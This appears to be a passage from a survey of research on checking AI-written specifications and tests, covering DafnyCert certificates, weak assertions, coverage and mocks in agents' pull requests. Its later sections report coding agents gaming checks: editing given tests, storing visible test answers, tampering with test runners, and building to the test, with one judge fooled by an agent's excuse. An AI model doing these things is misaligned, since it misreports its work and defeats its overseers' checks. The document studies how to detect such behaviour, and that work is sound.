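Mutants and altered results can reveal a gap, but they can't show that there are no gaps. A proof can show this if the task has only one right result for each input. For each specification, Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, tries to produce a certificate, a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny. A certificate proves either that the specification allows only one result per input or that it allows more than one.

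Let *X* be the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition, and *A*(*x*) the set of results that the postcondition allows for input *x*. A specification is

- *strong* if *X* is not empty and *A*(*x*) has exactly one member for every *x* in *X*;
- *weak* if *A*(*x*) has more than one member for some *x* in *X*;
- *vacuous* if *X* is empty;
- *infeasible* if *A*(*x*) is empty for some *x* in *X*.

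Here is a delivery-fee specification of each type.

| Precondition | Postcondition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Total is 0 or more | 0 from 50 up, 5 below 50 | strong |
| Total is 0 or more | 0 from 50 up | weak |
| Total is above 0 and below 0 | 0 from 50 up, 5 below 50 | vacuous |
| Total is 0 or more | 0 from 50 up, 5 up to and including 50 | infeasible |

The last one is infeasible because an order of exactly 50 would have to cost both 0 and 5. No program can satisfy it.

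To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a small extra program, called a harness, that calls the original program twice:

1. The harness takes two copies of the same valid input.
2. It calls the program once on each copy, giving results *y*₁ and *y*₂.
3. It asks Dafny to prove that *y*₁ = *y*₂.

This would be trivial if Dafny could look inside the program, since the same code gives the same result both times. But Dafny reasons about a call using only the specification of the program being called. All it knows is that both results satisfy the postcondition *Q*, so it has to prove that

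for every *x* in *X* and all *y*₁ and *y*₂, if *Q*(*x*, *y*₁) and *Q*(*x*, *y*₂), then *y*₁ = *y*₂.

Under the full delivery specification, both calls return 0 for an order of 60 and 5 for an order of 10, so the proof succeeds. Under the partial specification, the first call could return 5 for an order of 10 and the second could return 1,000, so the proof fails.

A successful proof shows that the specification allows at most one result. Dafny also verifies the original program, which rules out an infeasible specification by showing that at least one result is allowed. To check for a vacuous specification, DafnyCert has Dafny try to prove a false statement at the end of the harness. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. Dafny can miss a contradiction, so passing this check doesn't rule one out.

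The idea builds on *VeriEquivBench* (2025), whose check calls the program once and compares the result with an arbitrary value that satisfies the postcondition. Among 50 examples written by experts, the check helped its developers find nine that had an ambiguous specification or faulty code and were not already known to be flawed. One specification did not require an array to keep its length. But Dafny has less information about an arbitrary value than about the result of a real call, so some strong specifications fail the check. In Silva and colleagues' data, 453 of 587 strong specifications passed this check, and 515 passed the two-call harness.

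### Proving that a specification is weak

Dafny may fail to prove the harness even when a specification is strong. In one case, it needed a hint to prove that two lists were equal, even though it was already established that they had the same length and the same item in every position. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that a specification is weak. Showing weakness requires a separate certificate.

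That certificate consists of a second program and an input. Dafny must prove that both programs satisfy the specification, and running them on the input must give different results. DafnyCert finds the second program by mutating the original and keeping the mutants that still verify. It then runs the original and these mutants on up to 200 valid inputs until two results differ. Equivalent mutants cause no false alarms because they never give a different result.

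One program in VeriEquivBench takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take. It should return the smallest number of extra rungs the climber needs to reach the top. The benchmark labels the program's specification strong, but the postcondition requires only that the answer be 0 or more.

DafnyCert replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0. Dafny verified the replacement because 0 meets the specification's requirement of "0 or more". DafnyCert then found a revealing input, a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a climber whose longest step is 1. The climber needs a rung at every height from 1 to 462, so the original program returns 462, while the replacement returns 0. The specification is weak because it accepts both results.

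Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for all 3,910 programs in their dataset, which came from VeriEquivBench and a smaller benchmark called Dafny-Synthesis. DafnyCert produced 3,570 automatically, the researchers completed four by hand, and a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5 did the other 336 for about $90. The agent doesn't have to be trusted, because a separate program checks that each certificate leaves the original program and specification unchanged and contains no unproved assumptions, and then has Dafny recheck it. Of the specifications, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak.

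Many of the benchmarks' own labels were wrong. Some VeriEquivBench files contain several programs under one label, so the clearest comparison uses only files with a single program. Of the 359 specifications labelled strong in those files, 252 (70.2%) were weak. VeriEquivBench's labels recorded which step of an automatic process had produced each specification, and nobody had assessed the specifications. The Dafny-Synthesis labels, which people assigned by hand, were much more accurate, but about one in ten of the specifications labelled strong was weak.

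The certificates also provide a test of mutation scores. For 324 programs it couldn't certify automatically, DafnyCert used a mutation score instead, treating a specification as strong only if it rejected every mutant. This rule was barely better than chance. Of the 72 specifications that later proved strong, 61 had failed to reject at least one mutant because the mutant was equivalent to the original program. Another 21 specifications rejected every mutant but later proved weak. The 324 programs were the hardest cases, and a pass mark of 83% would have separated strong specifications from weak ones much better, but the researchers could find that mark only because they already knew which specifications were strong.

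Unlike scores, certificates don't measure how weak a specification is. "Any fee is allowed" and "orders of 50 or more cost 0" get the same label, although the second is much closer to what the shop wants. A model improving a specification therefore still needs a score that shows partial progress. The method also needs a program that already verifies, so the researchers left out 2,612 programs that Dafny couldn't verify. The remaining programs were small, self-contained exercises, so certificates for industrial software would probably take more work.

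### Strong specifications can be wrong

A specification can allow exactly one result and still require the wrong one. If a model writes that delivery is free only above 50, the specification is strong because it fixes the fee for every order, but the buggy program satisfies it and the correct program doesn't. Silva and colleagues found a specification in Dafny-Synthesis that allowed only one result, which didn't match the task's description.

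This is a particular danger when the model sees faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a verifier accepted an incorrect program under a model's specification. Usually the specification had copied the program's mistake rather than just being too loose. For GPT-5.5, this explained 81.82% of the cases. Tightening such a specification wouldn't help, because the faulty program would still satisfy it.

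Having two models formalize the same text separately can reveal misunderstandings. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, did this with the entry requirements of 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood-test results. One model wrote a specification and the other a program, and Dafny checked whether they matched. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote both, they matched in 59.3% of the usable cases. When GPT-5.6-luna wrote the specification and GPT-5.4-mini the program, the figure was 34.4%, and in 42.7% of cases the two models extracted contradictory limits.

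Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, because Maji told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer limits that the text implied. The results therefore don't show how often either model was wrong. Two models can also agree on the same misreading. Still, the results show a problem that testing with mutants would miss. Maji made the mutants by altering the specification's own limits, so a specification with the wrong age limit could still reject all of them.

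### Tasks with several right results

Weakness isn't always a fault either. One of Zhang and Zhai's functions returns the points closest to a given location. A mutant returned the right points in a different order and failed the project's test, which required one particular order. Zhang and Zhai recognized that the mutant was correct and removed it.

A specification that accepts the points in any order is weak by Silva and colleagues' definition, since it allows several results for the same input. Requiring one order would make the specification strong, but it would then reject correct programs. Requiring exact wording for the delivery program's error message would also leave less open, but it would reject correct programs, as the over-strict test suite did.

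If the acceptable differences are known in advance, the harness could allow for them, for example by having Dafny prove that two lists contain the same points rather than that they are identical. Otherwise someone has to decide whether the differences matter. A certificate of weakness makes that easier because it supplies an input and two results that the specification allows for it. A person who has never read a formal specification can see that 0 and 462 extra rungs can't both be right, but that two orderings of the same points can both be right.

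## Auditing the tests that coding agents write as they work

In a real project, an auditor usually has only the code and, if somebody kept it, the agent's log, rather than dozens of correct and wrong solutions on which to try the agent's tests. That is enough to check whether the tests assert anything, which lines they run, how much of the program they replace with stand-ins, and whether writing them helped the agent. Most of the evidence comes from pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept (merge) or reject.

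### Do the tests assert anything?

A test with no assertion usually fails only if the code crashes. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) looked for assertions in 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. For each test file changed in a pull request, they combined the changes into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. They searched the added lines for the assertion commands of common testing tools, then sorted the patches into eight categories, illustrated here with the delivery program.

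| Category | What the added lines contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W1 (weak) | no assertion | run the program on an order of 60 |
| W2 (weak) | only checks that something exists | the fee is not empty |
| W3 (weak) | only true-or-false checks | "delivery is free" is true |
| W4 (weak) | only checks that the code called something | the program called the payment service |
| W5 (weak) | only a comparison with a saved copy of the output | the receipt matches last week's |
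| S1 (strong) | a comparison with a value | the fee for an order of 60 is 0 |
| S2 (strong) | a check on an error, a type or the contents of a result | a total of −1 causes an error |
| S3 (strong) | two or more kinds of strong check | both of the above |

The five weak categories made up 80.2% of the patches. S1 accounted for 11.3% and S3 for 5.7%.

The four-in-five figure can include useful tests, because it is based on patches rather than whole tests. If an agent changes only a set-up line in an existing test, the patch has no assertion and counts as W1, even though the test still has its original assertion. Banik and colleagues therefore also report newly created files separately, since the patch is then the whole file. Among these files, the share of strong patches ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure largely reflects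 one agent between December 2024 and July 2025.

Sound tests can be classified as weak even in new files. The natural test for a leap-year function asserts that the answer for 1900 is false. This checks the result completely but would count as W3 because it is a true-or-false check. A test meant only to confirm that a program no longer crashes may need no assertion.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a test asserting that delivery costs 5 on an order of exactly 50 counts as S1 even though the expected value is wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 384 patches by hand, and the automatic label matched theirs on 86.7%. That is good evidence that the program can recognise the categories, but it doesn't show that tests in the strong categories catch more bugs.

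Banik and colleagues also asked whether maintainers favour better-checked work. After adjusting for the agent, pull request size, project popularity, type of task and programming language, they found that the odds of a merge were 1.28 times as high for pull requests in the S3 category as for those with only weak tests. If a pull request with weak tests had a 60% chance of being merged, a comparable S3 one would have about a 66% chance. Before adjustment, the merge rate was lower for S3 (59.7%, compared with 72.6% for weak tests), but the S3 pull requests added 4.2 times as much code and went to more popular projects. The strong tests may not be the cause of the higher adjusted odds, because a developer who insists on good tests may also give the agent clearer instructions.

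### Comparing agents with people

*All Smoke, No Alarm* does not compare agents' tests with people's, and people also write tests that check nothing. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all from the same 391 Java projects. Of the test methods added with an agent's help, 6.4% had no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% of those added by people.

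The 6.4% is far below 80.2% mainly because the two studies count different things. Milanese and colleagues looked at complete new tests and accepted any assertion, including those that Banik and colleagues call weak. The difference between agents and people may partly come from how they organise tests. People more often call a shared helper function from a test (24.8% of tests, compared with 20.6% for agents), and if the assertion is in the helper, the test seems to have none.

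*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nine TypeScript projects. Tests written entirely by an agent had a median of two assertions, compared with one for other tests. More assertions don't necessarily make a better test, since several may check nearly the same thing.

Comparisons like these can mislead if they pool projects. Suppose people include tests in 80 of 100 pull requests in project A and 2 of 10 in project B, while agents do so in 9 of 10 in project A and 30 of 100 in project B. Agents include tests more often in both projects, but in the pooled data people include them 75% of the time and agents only 35%, because most of the agents' pull requests are in project B, where tests are less common.

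Milanese and colleagues found a milder version of this. When they pooled all the projects, 60.1% of pull requests by agents changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those by people. Within a typical project, for changes of the same size, the figures were 55.0% for agents and 45.8% for people.

### Which lines do the tests run?

Coverage can show that no test ran the agent's new code, though it can't show that a test checks a result. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests that maintainers had merged. They ran each project's tests and recorded which of the agent's added lines ran. If the agent had also changed any tests, they reran the tests without those changes to measure how much coverage the changes had added.

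The existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. A project's tests can therefore all pass without running any of the code an agent changed.

Much of the Python gap seems to come from whole files that no test loads. Lines that import other code or define a function usually run as soon as a test loads the file, even if the test never calls the function. But 58.4% of the added import lines and 54.1% of the added definitions did not run in any test.

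The agents' own tests raised average coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, coverage rose in only 23 of 64 in Java (35.9%) and 136 of 605 in Python (22.5%). In 42.2% of these Java pull requests, coverage couldn't rise because existing tests already ran every changed line. That was rare in Python, where about three-quarters of the pull requests with no gain added tests that ran none of the changed lines existing tests had missed.

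Code that handles errors was the least tested. In Python, the tests left 81.0% of the 1,356 added error-handling lines unexecuted. In Java the share was 86.0%, but of only 43 lines. The delivery program has the same gap in testing if its tests try only ordinary orders and never a negative total.

Dipongkor and colleagues studied only agents, so these figures don't show that agents test their changes worse than people do. Milanese and colleagues compared the two groups in the 95 of their Java projects whose tests they could run. In pull requests that changed both code and tests, the tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in agents' work and 48.1% in people's, a difference that could easily be chance. The one clear difference was in pull requests that changed only tests, where agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they reached and people's ran 55.6%. Only 11 projects had such pull requests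 from both groups, so this result needs confirming.

### How much do the tests replace with stand-ins?

A mock is a stand-in for part of a program or for something it depends on. A test of a shop's checkout would normally use a mock payment service so that it doesn't charge a real card. Mocks also make tests faster and more predictable.

A test that uses a mock may no longer run the code that matters. Suppose a checkout program adds the delivery fee to the order total. A test replaces the fee function with a mock that always returns 0, then checks that an order of 60 comes to 60. The test would pass even if the real function charged 1,000. A mock can also fall out of date. If the real payment service changes the format of its replies, a test whose mock still uses the old format will keep passing while the shop's payments fail.

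Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how common mocks are in 2,168 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects. They searched the test files in more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They then checked 100 of the commits this search flagged, and 94 did add a mock.

Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. The difference was smaller within projects. In 179 projects where agents were very active, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%, a difference the researchers consider negligible.

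Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in Java. They compared individual tests of the same length, while Hora and Robbes counted whole commits without adjusting for size. A commit that adds ten tests is more likely to include a mock than a commit that adds one, so part of the 10-point gap may come from agents making larger changes.

Neither study judged whether the mocks were appropriate, which requires reading the tests. A quick check is whether the test would still pass if someone broke the function it is named after. Written instructions about mocking may help, but few projects give them. In October 2025, about 102,000 of the 112,000 instruction files for Claude Code on GitHub mentioned tests, but only about 13,000 mentioned mocks. Instructions may also not be enough. One project told agents never to mock anything except the language model, yet Hora and Robbes found five commits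 there in which agents added mocks, and in two of those commits the mocks didn't seem to involve the model.

### Tests that restate the code

A test can have a strong assertion, run every changed line and use no mocks, yet still take its expected value from faulty code, as in the mistaken `StringUtils.equals` test that Zhao and colleagues describe. Coding agents are especially likely to write such tests because they often write the program first and can run it to see what it returns.

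*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which tests written from faulty code found about 14% of faults, down from 25%. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes a way to study the problem in conditions closer to an agent's work. A model writes programs from a description, and the researchers keep only those that fail at least one of the benchmark's tests. If several programs fail, they choose the one that fails the fewest tests, since its fault is the hardest to notice. The same model then writes tests, which should catch its mistake.

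An agent's log can help an auditor spot this problem because it shows the order of events. In an example from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark for updating tests after a program changes, the agent Codex CLI wrote a new test with the wrong expected result, ran it, and corrected the expected result after the test failed. That change was right, but if the program had been at fault, the same steps would have turned a correct test into a wrong one. An auditor should therefore compare each such change with the original request.

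Existing tests can also become outdated when code changes. In the same benchmark, agents ran the tests and fixed whatever failed, so they tended to miss tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour. This could matter in practice, because Milanese and colleagues found that agents added tests more often than people working on the same projects but were less likely to modify or delete existing ones.

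### Does writing tests help the agent?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from late 2025 on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Every model ran in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that works by typing commands and can choose whether to write tests. The researchers counted the new test files and what they contained.

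| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with a new test file | Assertions | Printed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 2,159 | 8,462 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 466 | 1,382 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | not counted | not counted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 1,527 | 9,758 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 3,115 | 16,885 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 1,529 | 7,709 |

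GPT-5.2 wrote almost no test files but solved nearly as many tasks as the top-scoring models. It may still have checked its work by running the project's existing tests or typing short checks directly as commands, which the count of test files leaves out.

For every assertion, the test files contained about five commands that print a value, not counting prints of fixed text such as a row of dashes. Printing the fee for an order of 50 can help an agent find a bug, because the agent can check whether the number makes sense. But a print command doesn't fail when the value is wrong, so a file that only prints values, if used as a success criterion, accepts every program that doesn't crash.

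The researchers then changed the instructions, telling two models to write at least one new test file per task and two others, which usually wrote tests, not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points | −3.7% |
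| Kimi K2 Thinking | no new tests | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | no new tests | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points | −32.9% |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they largely determine the cost. Discouraging agents from writing tests therefore saved a lot of money, while none of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. Gemini's small drop in tokens could also be due to chance.

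The models mostly followed the new instructions. GPT-5.2, for example, went from writing no test file to writing one on 466 of the 500 tasks. It still solved 359 tasks in total, but it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions.

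The tests may have made a difference even though the effect wasn't significant. Kimi K2 Thinking's interval includes a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 tasks, which is more than many users would accept in exchange for halving the tokens. Chen and colleagues say that their comparisons "do not establish equivalent effectiveness". Some of the original runs also used a different release of mini-SWE-agent, so the instructions may not be the only thing that changed.

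It also doesn't show that the tests were bad. GPT-5.2 failed 141 tasks under its original instructions. If it had written perfect tests that exposed every one of those failures, but could fix only a tenth of them, it would have solved 14 more tasks. That is a gain of 2.8 points, which is at the edge of the interval for its actual result. Good tests can have little effect if the agent mainly struggles to repair bugs it already knows about, or if the existing tests and typed commands expose the same failures.

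A bad test can also help an agent, for instance by printing a value that reveals the cause of a bug. The number of tasks solved measures how useful the tests were during that one repair, but it doesn't show whether they would accept someone else's correct fix or catch a later mistake. To find out, an auditor could save the test files and run them on other correct and wrong patches for the same bug, as SWEPatchTest does. The auditor would need to sort the files first, because an agent may write a test for a half-finished version of its fix and never update it.

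## Detecting agents that game or change the checks

An agent that does the work and also controls the check on it has a conflict of interest. It can pass the check by improving the work or by making the check easier, and the second often takes less effort. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards passing tests reinforces whatever made them pass, including shortcuts.

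Three behaviours are worth separating, because different methods catch them. Suppose an agent has to write the delivery program.

- It writes undemanding tests for its own work. Its program wrongly charges for delivery at exactly 50, but it tests only orders of 10 and 60 and reports that it has finished.
- It changes a check it was given. The shop supplied a test that expects free delivery at 50, and the agent edits the test to expect a fee of 5.
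- It fits the work to the checks it can see. The shop's tests cover orders of 10, 49, 50 and 60, and the program stores those four answers without computing any others.

### When the agent's own tests are too easy

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures what happens when a coding agent has only its own checks to rely on. It uses 280 chains of 20 coding requests, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result.

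The ten models tested completed an average of 95% of the requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with code that passed every hidden test. Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, and those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

Running an agent's tests on held-out solutions can show that the tests are weak, but not whether the agent gamed them or is bad at testing, since both can produce the same test file.

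Asking another model to review the finished code worked poorly. Ten models each judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and were right 53% of the time on average. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model got more than 15 on the combined score that Yin and colleagues use for checkers, where 0 is useless and 100 is perfect.

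### Comparing files before and after

The simplest way to catch an altered check is to compare the test files the agent leaves behind with a saved copy. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025, revised May 2026) uses this as one of three detection methods. The benchmark gives each agent a folder containing a hard programming-contest problem, some of its tests and the script that runs them, all of which the agent can edit.

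The comparison reliably detects changes to a file, but a person still has to decide whether they matter. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the script's time limit, which the researchers counted as reward hacking even though the program also passed under the original script. In several other runs, it deleted the script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. An agent may also have a good reason to edit a test, such as correcting a wrong expected answer.

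Comparing test files can't catch a program that stores the expected answers, or one that interferes with how the tests run without changing the files.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made cheating easier to recognise by giving agents tests that contradict the task. In one version, they changed a single expected answer. In the other, they kept the original test and added a copy that expects a different answer. For the delivery program, the description could say that delivery is free from 50 up, while a test expects a fee of 5 at 50.

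The main instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest agent therefore fails the tests, and any pass means the agent disobeyed the instructions or departed from the description. The researchers altered SWE-bench tasks and contest problems. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered tests that the original fix or the unrepaired code could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version.

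GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. When the tests were contradictory, stricter instructions lowered its pass rate much more on contest problems than on SWE-bench. The rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest on contest problems, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench.

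These rates show what agents do when the tests conflict with the task, not how often they cheat on ordinary work. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the cases the agent corrected a wrong test, which a user might want even though the instructions forbade it. The method also misses agents that try to cheat and fail. This may help explain why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were easier in their original form, since a cheating agent still has to pass all the other tests to succeed.

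The models in that study are now old. Anthropic has tested newer ones on impossible coding problems, though these may not be the same as ImpossibleBench's. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card (the report a developer publishes about a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's hacking rate as 37.5%, or 20.0% with an instruction not to hack. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked at a rate of 45.0% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the same kind of instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

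Evaluators can also plant a shortcut in a task that an honest agent can solve, and have the software record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) did this in text games, where 12 models took a planted shortcut in about 17% of runs on average. The method needs no judge, but it misses any shortcut that nobody planted. It can also raise false alarms, because some shortcuts count as taken if the agent merely opens the wrong file.

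### How well judges spot gaming

An LLM judge can look for gaming in the finished program or in the record of how the agent produced it. The judge in EvilGenie saw only the problem and the final program. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. On the other nine, where the tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases, though most of these four errors were debatable.

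This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The paper reports 12 genuine cases in 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, and its breakdown suggests that only four involved problems with sound tests. A judge that catches 70% of cases would catch all four about a quarter of the time. People mainly reviewed runs that an automatic method had flagged, so the count may leave out cases that every method missed.

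AI judges caught less of the cheating on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the full records of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one task, an agent had to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings. The test had been altered to expect the outdated name to take priority over the new one, and the agent wrote code that did this, explaining that it was preserving compatibility with older programs. The judge accepted the explanation, although the code contradicted the purpose of the task.

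False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. METR reported a 16.7% miss rate and a 4.6% false-alarm rate for a judge. If those rates applied to the 789 runs, the judge would flag about 15 genuine cases and 35 innocent ones, so people would need to check the flagged runs before anyone acted on them.

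The Qwen Team at Alibaba reviewed a fuller record, including each agent's commands, file edits and network use. The team's paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), sorts suspicious behaviour in training runs of a Qwen-Turbo model into seven categories. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the work to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
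| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the change around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the system that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for a fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Five of the seven behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its earlier security measures had made these behaviours less rewarding. Agents may also resort to them on tasks they are already failing. Only retrieving an existing solution was associated with a much higher pass rate, and comparing test files would not detect it.

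The team then penalised flagged behaviour during training. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone who saw only the test results would have concluded that the monitoring made the model worse. But the same kind of monitor was used both to assign penalties and to produce the final figures, so a passing run with a shortcut it couldn't recognise would be counted as passing without one.

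### Why two studies disagree about held-out tests

A program that merely stores the answers to visible tests should fail on tests it hasn't seen. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Across three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three used a rough rule that didn't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

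The hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's solutions used a rough rule that happened to pass both sets of tests. In a few other runs, Claude Code stored some of the answers but failed even the visible tests, so a filter that checks only passing programs would have missed these runs. The researchers concluded that the hidden tests added little to what the judge had found.

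By contrast, held-out tests are the whole basis of SpecBench, a benchmark from May 2026. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 large programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features. The score is

reward-hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

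One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores was 97 points. Codex, asked to write a compiler, produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, so it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software kept the fake because it chose between versions by their visible scores.

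Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from joined tables. The researchers say this was not deliberate, but the program still has a reward-hacking gap of 65 points under the formula.

A program can easily have a positive gap without any gaming. Suppose each feature of a program works 90% of the time and failures are independent. Tests of single features will pass 90% of the time, and tests that combine three features will pass 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, which gives a gap of 17 points. This could partly explain why the gap tended to grow with program size. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

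The two papers disagree less than they seem to, mainly because they measure different things. EvilGenie compared hidden tests with people's decisions about whether an agent had cheated, while SpecBench defines reward hacking as the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Their tests also differed. EvilGenie's hidden tests came from the same pool as its visible ones and so shared their blind spots, while SpecBench's were of a different and harder kind. EvilGenie's contest programs were also short enough for a judge to read in full. Hidden tests are good at showing that a program doesn't do what its visible score suggests, but finding out whether the agent cheated requires looking at the code or the record of what it did.

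### When the requested work never runs

Even good hidden tests can miss a failure if they check the wrong part of the work. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a library that other programmers could reuse. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour on a demonstration page, which was supposed to call the library.

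In six runs without access to the suite, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the suite and see which tests failed but couldn't see the tests' code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 12, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, leaving that part of the library unused or missing. Additional hidden tests of the same page wouldn't have exposed this.

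The researchers found it by reading the code, then confirmed it by disabling parts of the library. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests passed both before and after they disabled the code for resizing columns, so the tests had never depended on the library. The same change in a sound Claude run made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The method resembles mutation testing, but here, if the tests still pass after the change, the requested part isn't in use.

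Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a proper library could pass them all. It is still a clear case of fitting the work to the tests. The study covers one task and three runs per model in each condition, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Telling gaming from poor skill

Some evidence points clearly to gaming, such as a table of stored test answers or an edit that the instructions forbade. Weak tests are harder to interpret, because the agent may have deliberately avoided a difficult case or may not have thought of it.

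The most direct way to tell gaming from poor skill would be to check whether a model writes weaker tests when they will judge its own code. A literature search, which was not exhaustive, found no such experiment. Researchers could give the same model the same task description and program many times, saying in half the runs that the tests will decide whether the model's own work passes and in the other half that they will judge someone else's. They would then run all the tests on the same held-out solutions. If the tests meant for the model's own work caught fewer wrong solutions, that would suggest gaming, while equally weak tests in both groups would suggest poor skill.

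Existing studies offer only indirect evidence, because their results don't show how models write tests. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) looked for favouritism in judging by having GPT-5 rescore 30 programs that Claude Sonnet had scored. GPT-5 scored every developer's models higher than Sonnet did, and the paper concludes that neither judge favoured its own family. But the gap between the judges was smallest on code by Anthropic's models. A slight preference by Sonnet would produce that pattern, and 30 programs are too few to rule one out. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did favour their own output.

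Changing the circumstances while keeping the model the same is more informative. GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory contest problems fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions changed, so most of the cheating can't have come from a lack of skill. Similarly, the Claude agent in *Building to the Test* wrote no test files when it was given a suite to use, even though it was able to write them. Without a suite, it wrote 10 or 11 per run.

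### Separating the writer from the solver

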